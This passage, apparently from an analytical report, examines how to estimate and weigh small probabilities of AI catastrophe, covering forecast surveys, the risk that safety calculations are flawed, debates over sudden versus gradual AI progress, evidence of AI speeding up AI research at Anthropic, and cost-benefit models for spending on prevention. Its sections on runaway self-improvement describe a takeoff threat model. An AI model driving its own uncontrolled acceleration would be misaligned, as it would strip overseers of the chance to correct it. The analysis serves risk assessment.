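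The experiment changed the format and the list of examples at the same time, so it can't show which one caused the difference. In a follow-up, the institute took the least likely events off the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been poor judges of rare events, or they may only have meant that the risk was very low. Karger also mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she was optimistic about AI and put the probability of extinction at about 15%. Some people may mean only "probably not" whether they answer 2%, 15% or 1 in 30 million.

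The question's format may affect experts and superforecasters less than the public. Most of the tournament's experts already had views on these risks, and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But as of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second format on either group. Even if the experts' answers fell by a factor of only 750, a thousandth of the public's factor, their median of 3% for extinction from AI would become 1 in 25,000. The institute has started to test different formats on questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from a bee sting. These tests may show whether percentages inflate estimates of small probabilities or examples of rare events deflate them.

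### When the calculation is wrong

Some small probabilities come from a calculation instead of a survey. This is common in engineering, and a developer might offer such a figure to show that a model is safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and S means that the argument is sound, then

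P(X) = P(X if S) × P(S) + P(X if not S) × P(not S)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

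One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The physicists who designed the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that arithmetic errors make 1% to 2% of doses wrong, even though the people who calculate them know that lives depend on it.

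A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated a risk below two in a billion per year that the collider would produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The analysis did contain a flaw. It relied on the Earth having survived natural particle collisions, but nobody would have been there to notice if it had not. The collider had run for five years before Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark saw the problem. Their corrected estimate was still tiny, below one in a trillion per year.

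Doubt about an argument could raise or lower a probability. It should usually raise a calculated figure of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher, and lower an estimate near certainty. An added risk of one in 100,000 hardly changes an estimate of 10%. Correcting for such doubt therefore matters much more for a developer's calculated safety figure than for a panel's median of one in a hundred. A forecaster's judgement should also already allow for mistakes in their own reasoning, so a further allowance would count the same doubt twice.

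The correction can reverse the decision of the company with the new model. Suppose its safety team calculates a one-in-100,000 chance that publication leads to the larger catastrophe, a loss of 25,000 units. If that estimate is right, publishing is worth about +9.75. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the team's argument is flawed and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is. These figures are invented, but neither is extreme. Together they add 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% to the probability of catastrophe, which lowers the value of publishing to about −15.3.

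The 5% is the hardest number to defend, and Ord and colleagues concede that people usually have very little idea what value to use. Their reasoning also doesn't imply that we should avoid every action with an imaginable danger. Without a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, dropping it seems just as likely to do so as not dropping it, so the two risks cancel out.

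### Ignorance is not safety

People who agree that the forecasts are unreliable still need some idea of how large the risk is. The main reply to the sceptics is that ignorance doesn't make it small. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of arguing that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect.

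Past events don't settle how likely AI is to kill everyone. Alexander notes that none of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires a separate argument. Alexander is less convincing when he adds that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule would give 50% each to "AI kills everyone", "AI kills some people but not everyone" and "AI kills nobody", which adds up to 150% instead of 100%.

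Uncertainty moves an estimate towards whatever a person expects by default. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* describes an argument between Alice, who thinks disaster is likely, and Bob, who tells her to lower her estimate because people are bad at predicting new technology. They may agree completely about how unpredictable AI is, but Bob thinks things will go well unless something specific goes wrong, and Alice thinks the opposite. The same uncertainty therefore makes him more optimistic and her more pessimistic. In the formula with S, they disagree about P(X if not S).

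If a 1% estimate is unreliable, that is no reason to replace it with zero or with 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude from the difficulty of measuring the risk that it is low, but they do say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader's comment below their essay fairly asks how they can know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They leave the answer to a later essay.

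### Scenario writers and underwriters

Better estimates may be possible without a long record of disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing people who write disaster scenarios with insurance underwriters, who price risks. It argues that the main obstacle to estimating AI risk is that nobody can list all the disasters AI might cause, and an analyst can't give a probability to an event nobody has thought of. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

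The precedent is the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which sent insurers a detailed account of a hypothetical car bomb spreading radioactive material over Atlanta, including the street corner and wind direction, and asked each company to estimate its losses. For AI, an agency would write a similar scenario. Underwriters would estimate its probability over a given period and the resulting loss, while tracking real incidents. The agency would then revise the risk estimate, publish it with the scenario, and start on the next scenario. In the simplest model, disasters occur at random at an average yearly rate λ, and the expected loss over t years is λ × t × the average loss. If λ is 0.001 and the average loss is $50 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year.

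This would partly meet the demand for explanation, because a critic could challenge a particular step in the scenario instead of a bare number. But the probabilities might still be unreliable. In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate how much they would lose, not how likely the attack is, so it is mainly a precedent for estimating losses. Each added detail also makes a scenario less probable, and a regulator cares about attacks in any city, not just on one street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove deep uncertainty, and even a long list of scenarios leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined.

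### Checking a number before using it

A reader should first ask where a small probability came from. If it came from a count of past events, the reader should examine the reference class. A calculation needs an allowance for error, and a judgement needs a range and a written reason. In a working paper on existential risk assessment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, Rowe and Beard likewise recommend considering the type of probability and stating how much confidence it deserves.

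If the number is a judgement, a useful check is to ask the forecaster for it again as "1 in X" instead of a percentage, next to some familiar risks. An answer that moves from 2% to 3% is at least a stable opinion, but one that moves to one in a million is too unstable to use in an expected-value calculation. The forecaster's record on rare events is also more informative than a good overall score, which mostly reflects other kinds of questions.

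To check a calculation, Ord and colleagues advise having other people repeat it, looking for a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, and appointing a team to argue that the danger is real. They also suggest checking the same method's predictions about smaller, more frequent disasters. For example, the LEAP experts gave the smaller AI disaster a 31% chance by the end of 2035. If no such event happens by then, we will learn little about how accurate the estimate was, because the experts already thought that outcome more likely. Three or four such events would be strong evidence that their estimate was too low.

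It also helps to work out the decision at both ends of the range before arguing about which is right. For the company with a gain of 10 units, whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a thousand affects the decision only if the loss is between about 1,000 and 10,000 units.

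## Whether AI capabilities could jump, and what that would change

The expert panel's median estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 is about twelve times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Anyone who wants a single probability therefore has to judge how fast AI will improve, and whether it could improve suddenly.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by comparing a new record with the old trend. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later an invention raises it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large.

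AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, and found that 20 of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in message speed, and nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. But many of the apparent jumps are doubtful, because the earlier trend was too unclear to extrapolate. Only ten events produced a large jump that clearly broke with the past. On average, about 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were jumps of this kind. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that it expected to contain jumps.

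Neither of the two AI cases in the collection had a ten-year jump. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without one. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, didn't produce one either, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. Some advances in other fields changed the speed of later progress. After a British jet set an airspeed record in 1956, the record's average annual gain rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

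AI Impacts' threshold of ten years' progress in a single jump is very demanding for AI. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every 3.5 months. Ten years at that rate would be 34 doublings, or a factor of about 20 billion. A jump of one year's progress would fall short of the threshold, but regulators should certainly count it because it would multiply task length by about ten.

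### Test scores, abilities and speed

A test score can leap when the ability behind it has grown steadily. To put many models on one scale, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a formula for the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 1 and ability rises in steps of two units, from four units below the difficulty to four above, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The score rises steeply in the middle even though ability is rising steadily. Near the top the score hardly moves, so a real jump in ability could pass unnoticed.

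A dispute in 2022 and 2023 over "emergent abilities" was largely about this problem. Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, that small language models failed almost completely and larger ones could suddenly do. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the suddenness often came from scoring that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a whole ten-digit answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 80% to 90% and then 99%, the share of perfect answers rises from 11% to 35% and then 90%.

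That reply explains many sudden rises in test scores, but it is less reassuring about harm. Breaking into a company's network may also require ten steps in a row to succeed. Successful attacks would then go from rare to routine just as suddenly, even if the attacker's skill at each step had improved smoothly.

Growth can also be very fast without a jump. Task lengths that double every 3.5 months increase tenfold in a year while staying on trend. A forecaster who knows the trend can see this coming, which is an advantage over a jump, but the advantage may be small for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

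### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano expects AI progress to be continuous. He argues that many people will work on powerful AI if it is obviously valuable, and that most progress is gradual in fields with a lot of money and effort. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. If the field is important, investors notice the new approach while it is still catching up, so there is plenty of data before it overtakes the old one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his prediction that AI capable of producing 50% economic growth will come before AI capable of producing 100%, probably by years. His prediction is about performance, and he does not say that AI is safe or even that the risk will emerge gradually.

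Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of superintelligent AI, expects a sudden break. He compares AI that improves AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size. The total that follows from one improvement is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit. A small change in the system can therefore make an enormous difference to the result. Yudkowsky also points to evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft.

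Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at AI research before it is good at it, so k will rise gradually and people will notice the effects. His historical argument is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as a field. In 1903 flight was a fairly crowded field if balloons and airships are included, but the Wright brothers had few rivals in powered aeroplanes. Jumps average out in a broadly defined field, but that is little help if one narrow technology does most of the damage, as the atomic bomb might have done.

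In 2021 Christiano, the best-known defender of continuous progress, gave a probability of about 30% to a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in one year before it has doubled over four years. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years. He gave 10% to 20% to Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario. So even he considered a sudden break far too likely to ignore. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* takes a similar position. It puts the chance of a jump in an arbitrary technology quite low, and finds it uncompelling, "but not decisively so", to argue that AGI would be an exception.

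### Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its skill at attacking software. To look for an acceleration in capabilities, Anthropic combined the results of hundreds of tests into one index and compared the slope of the trend before and after a chosen date. Depending on the date, the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. The range is wide because there are very few models in the later part of the trend and few of the tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview.

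Anthropic later calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above an old trend of 13.6 points a year, so it arrived about five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model announced nine days later, was only one point above the same line. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Benjamin Todd, considers four explanations for the result. It may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have trained the model with an unusually large amount of computing power, which could not keep growing at that rate. AI may have learned general skills that carry over to much longer tasks, or it may already have been speeding up its own development. Todd thought at the time that a fluke or a one-off increase in computing power was most likely.

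The jump is clearest in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests and puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *How good is Mythos?* pools a different set of results and puts it within a month of the trend. Its strongest evidence is the CyberGym test, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. But Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest score they could get on this test. Newer and harder tests show a much larger gap, so Epoch AI's estimate is better supported.

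Even so, most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit known software weaknesses. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

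### AI that speeds up AI research

By the end of 2026 there was better evidence of a lasting acceleration. Epoch AI had already found in April that three of its four measures of AI progress had sped up. The best fit was a one-off rise when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as for other models. These three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. The fourth measure, in which models had only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

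METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate as 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

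Outsiders cannot fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published data do help with the question of whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or part of a steeper trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress equally fast before and after it. A steeper trend fits better once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

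If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the pace of overall AI progress requires research to more than double in speed. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency with which the developer uses it, so the growth rates of the two add up. If compute contributes c to total growth and efficiency contributes s, doubling the total while c stays the same requires efficiency to grow at c + 2s. That is three times its old rate if the two contributions were equal, and 2.5 times if efficiency contributed twice as much as compute. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

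Better efficiency comes from experiments, which require both researchers' work and compute. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

rate of efficiency gains ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If compute stays fixed, research labour has to become four to nine times as productive for efficiency to improve two to three times as fast. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the factor currently needed to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report being about twelve times as productive with the company's internal models. Such reports deserve some suspicion, because software engineers in a METR study cited by Todd greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

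Other estimates of the productivity gain needed to double overall progress differ widely. In April, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a true fourfold gain would already make progress 1.75 times as fast, but puts the real gain at that time at only about 1.55-fold. These estimates differ mainly over how much a shortage of compute slows researchers.

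Whether the acceleration could run away depends on the same assumption. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that some economic models predict automated research would compress many years of progress into months. Under Cotra's square-root rule, a fixed supply of compute slows this process but cannot stop it, because research that is a hundred times as productive still improves efficiency ten times as fast. If every discovery instead requires a fixed amount of compute, extra research labour adds nothing once all the compute is in use. Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that if half of a project is non-programming work that AI cannot speed up, even instant programming can at most double the output.

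*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is a lot to infer from about a year of faster progress at one company, measured mostly on tasks with clear answers. People could also choose to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to do so, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

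So far, events look more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's. AI became a useful research assistant before it could do the most important research alone, and METR measured the effect. But this does not show that k will stay below 1, and the time between the first measurable effect and a runaway process could be short.

### What a jump does to the decision

Some of the panel's forecasters expected a warning event to prompt governments to act before a much larger disaster. Suppose that, at the old rate of progress, AI would become able to cause a disaster that kills 50 people three years before it could cause one that kills a tenth of humanity. If progress becomes twice as fast, governments have 18 months to learn from the smaller disaster. If AI jumps ahead by three years, it gains both abilities at once, and there may be no warning. Anyone who expects a jump therefore has less reason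 to count on a warning.

A jump also makes tests on earlier models much less informative about later ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before Mythos Preview, turned security flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test on the same browser, Mythos Preview used four separate flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. A company that used the first result to predict the next model's abilities would have badly underestimated them.

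Even a sound test result goes out of date faster when progress speeds up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. At twice the old speed, those months contained more than seven months' worth of earlier progress. Before publishing a model's weights, a company should therefore test that specific model and allow for the better tools people will later use with it.

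Finally, a jump in general ability could raise several risks at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a jump, and that a jump would create a 10% chance of a major cyberattack and a separate 10% chance of an engineered pandemic. Assume for simplicity that neither can happen otherwise. Each disaster then has a probability of 1%. The chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, because both depend on the jump. If they were independent, it would be one in 10,000. A government that plans for each disaster separately, as if they were independent, would therefore underestimate the chance of facing both by a factor of ten.

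### Combining rapid and slow progress

The panel's figures show how much an unlikely scenario can contribute to the total risk. Suppose a regulator believes there is a 10% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 90% chance of slow progress. The panel's median probabilities of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then are 1% and 0.08%, so the regulator's overall probability is

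0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.08% = 0.1% + 0.072% = 0.172%

or about one in 580. Rapid progress accounts for 0.1/0.172, or 58%, of that risk, although the regulator thinks it nine times less likely than slow progress.

| Chance of rapid progress | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | Share of the risk from rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.089% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.172% | 58% |
| 30% | 0.356% | 84% |
| 50% | 0.54% | 93% |

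Rapid progress contributes more than half of the risk if its probability exceeds about 7.4%. A regulator who plans only for the most likely scenario would then ignore most of the risk.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because combining the medians may not give the median of the experts' overall probabilities. For example, three experts might estimate the risk under slow progress at 0.01%, 0.08% and 1%, and under rapid progress, in the same order, at 5%, 0.1% and 1%. The two medians are again 0.08% and 1%, which combine to 0.172%. But if each expert also gives rapid progress a 10% chance, their overall probabilities are 0.509%, 0.082% and 1%, and the median is 0.509%, about three times as high. To avoid this problem, a survey would have to ask each expert for the probability of rapid progress too, and calculate each expert's overall probability before taking the median.

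The two scenarios also leave out the possibility that progress could fall between them or go well beyond the rapid one. If the regulator moved one percentage point of probability from slow progress to an extreme jump with a 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, as much as the entire rapid scenario contributes.

The panel answered in May and June 2026, months before METR published its findings on Anthropic. Those findings mainly affect the estimated chance of rapid progress, and much less the estimate of how dangerous it would be. A regulator who raised that chance from 10% to 30% because of them would roughly double the overall probability of catastrophe, from 0.172% to 0.356%, without changing either of the panel's estimates.

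## Putting frequent and rare harms on one scale

A regulator who has estimated the probability of a catastrophe can't compare it with the money people lose to fraud every year, because the two are in different units. For disasters that kill people, the simplest common unit is expected deaths, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a disaster that kills a tenth of them kills 820 million. The LEAP experts' median probability of such a disaster from AI by 2050 was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. For the smaller disaster, which kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, it was 62%. At the minimum death tolls, that gives

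0.01 × 820 million = 8.2 million expected deaths

0.05 × 820 million = 41 million expected deaths

0.62 × 50 = 31 expected deaths

If progress is slow, the rare disaster then looks about 260,000 times as bad as the likely one, and 1.3 million times as bad if progress is rapid.

These ratios exaggerate the contrast. Both death counts are minimums, and many events that kill at least fifty people would kill far more, while the toll of an event that kills a tenth of humanity can be at most ten times the minimum. An event can also meet the lower threshold by causing $100 billion of damage and no deaths. The panel was asked whether at least one such event would happen by 2050, but fraud and break-ins happen every day. To include these everyday harms, the regulator needs an exchange rate between money and deaths.

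### The value of a statistical life

Governments already use such a rate when they decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in their individual risks of death that together prevent one expected death. It isn't the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million, in a table last updated in March 2026. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would pay $14.2 million in total and could expect one fewer death among them.

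Economists estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay or observing what they do. US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen since, because the department adjusts it for prices and incomes.

At this rate, $100 billion of damage is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths. If the smaller disaster did that much damage and killed nobody, it would count as about 4,400 expected deaths instead of 31. The ratio with slow progress would then fall from 260,000 to about 1,900.

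Counting harm that recurs every year narrows the gap further. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected that, with slow AI progress, Americans would report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031. Over 25 years at that rate, losses would total $1.15 trillion, equivalent to about 81,000 statistical lives. Because these losses are American, they should be compared with American deaths. A 1% chance that a tenth of 330 million Americans die amounts to 330,000 expected deaths, worth about $4.7 trillion, which is only about four times the cybercrime losses.

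If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, the expected loss drops to $470 billion, and losses from cybercrime are more than twice as large. For a regulator who counts only American losses, which harm is larger can therefore depend on whether the regulator accepts an estimate of one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The comparison is rough. It may overstate the relative harm of cybercrime, because AI causes only part of all cybercrime, thieves keep some of what their victims lose, and a disaster could kill far more than a tenth of the population. It may also understate it, because many victims never report their losses.

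### The case for spending more now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the same exchange rate to argue that the US government spends far too little on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity, these estimates give each American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

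They then consider a package of precautions that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's own risk of death then falls by five ninths as much, or at least 0.055 percentage points, so the benefit to Americans is

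0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 lives

At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at once and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate US agencies use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion. Americans who are already alive would get about 80% of the years of life saved, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which is enough to make the package worth buying. At a current value of $14.2 million per life, the total discounted benefit is about $1.3 trillion.

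The weakest input is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and their own best estimate is five times as high. But anyone who accepts the LEAP panel's estimate of a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow can't also believe that AI precautions alone would cut the risk by 0.1 points in that time.

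The AI measures in the package cost at most $10 billion, so they need to achieve much less. At the same low value per life, they pay for themselves if they lower the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. The case for the pandemic measures is even more secure, because they would be worth funding even if no pandemic ever killed five billion people. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting their yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

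### How much of national income?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same kind of valuation. At $10 million per life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of national output in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In Jones's model, the best share of income s to spend on reducing the risk of extinction satisfies

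s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction and V is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. With yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, V is about 180. η is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With η = 0.01 and δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

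Since η changes with spending, Jones also solves a fuller version. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, of which money can remove at most half. He also assumes that spending a year's national output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones varies the assumptions at random across ten million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% of output, but it is zero in a third of them.

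The justified spending is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay the same. Solving Jones's equations puts the cut-off at about 0.24%, or one in 420. At a 1% risk of extinction, giving up nearly a sixth of national output is justified. This sharp change depends on his assumption that risk falls smoothly and rather slowly as spending rises. If a few cheap measures would remove much of the danger, as Shulman and Thornley believe, they are worth buying even at a 0.1% risk.

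In this model, δ is each person's chance of dying. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills exactly a tenth of humanity gives each person a 0.1% chance of dying, which is below the cut-off. Putting the panel's 1% directly into Jones's formula therefore overstates each person's risk by up to a factor of ten.

### Growth against extinction

Precautions aren't the only thing to weigh against the risk. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for the sake of economic growth. Suppose AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year but brings a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

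δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. At a yearly risk of 1%, the expected loss is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should continue. At 2%, the loss is 12% and it should stop at once.

Even at 1%, society should not continue forever. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption, so v rises until it reaches g/δ = 10, when society should stop. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society continues for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, it stops after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of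 4%. Economists often use values of 2 or more, but the choice of γ matters as much as anything AI experts could tell us about the risk.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. With γ = 2, Jones finds that growth of 10% justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. If AI also raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. Bostrom's comparison with the heart patient depends on the same effect. Jones adds that it may be better to delay AI while people make it safer. That option lowers the acceptable risk, because much of the benefit is still available after a delay.

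### Counting people who don't exist yet

All of these totals ignore people who would be born later. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's future will contain a trillion people if nothing goes wrong. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths among people alive today, the same as a 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity. If the lost future lives count as much as present ones, the expected loss from the extinction risk rises more than a hundredfold, to about a billion lives. The expected loss from the smaller catastrophe rises much less, as long as the survivors rebuild.

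When Jones counts even one future generation, as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% of output to 29.5%. But concern for the future can also favour taking risks. If AI doubles the length of every later life, it doubles the total amount of life in each generation, so somebody who weighs all generations equally would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange.

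Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments can't base their policy on the value of future generations. Many citizens reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if those people never existed. A government that accepted this idea would find almost any sacrifice worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay scientists large salaries not to work on dangerous technologies, or to build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and voters would soon remove it from office.

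They also argue that using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would sacrifice little, because the best precautions against extinction already pass that test and later ones add less. For example, an engineered pathogen might have a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point. A second measure that then halves the other chance lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

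This is a reason to expect diminishing returns, but the numbers are invented and don't show that the remaining gap is small. The argument is also about what voters will support, which can change. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the question prompted them to think about long-term consequences. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year for shelters from which survivors could rebuild, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them without overriding anybody's preferences.

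### When the expected loss is infinite

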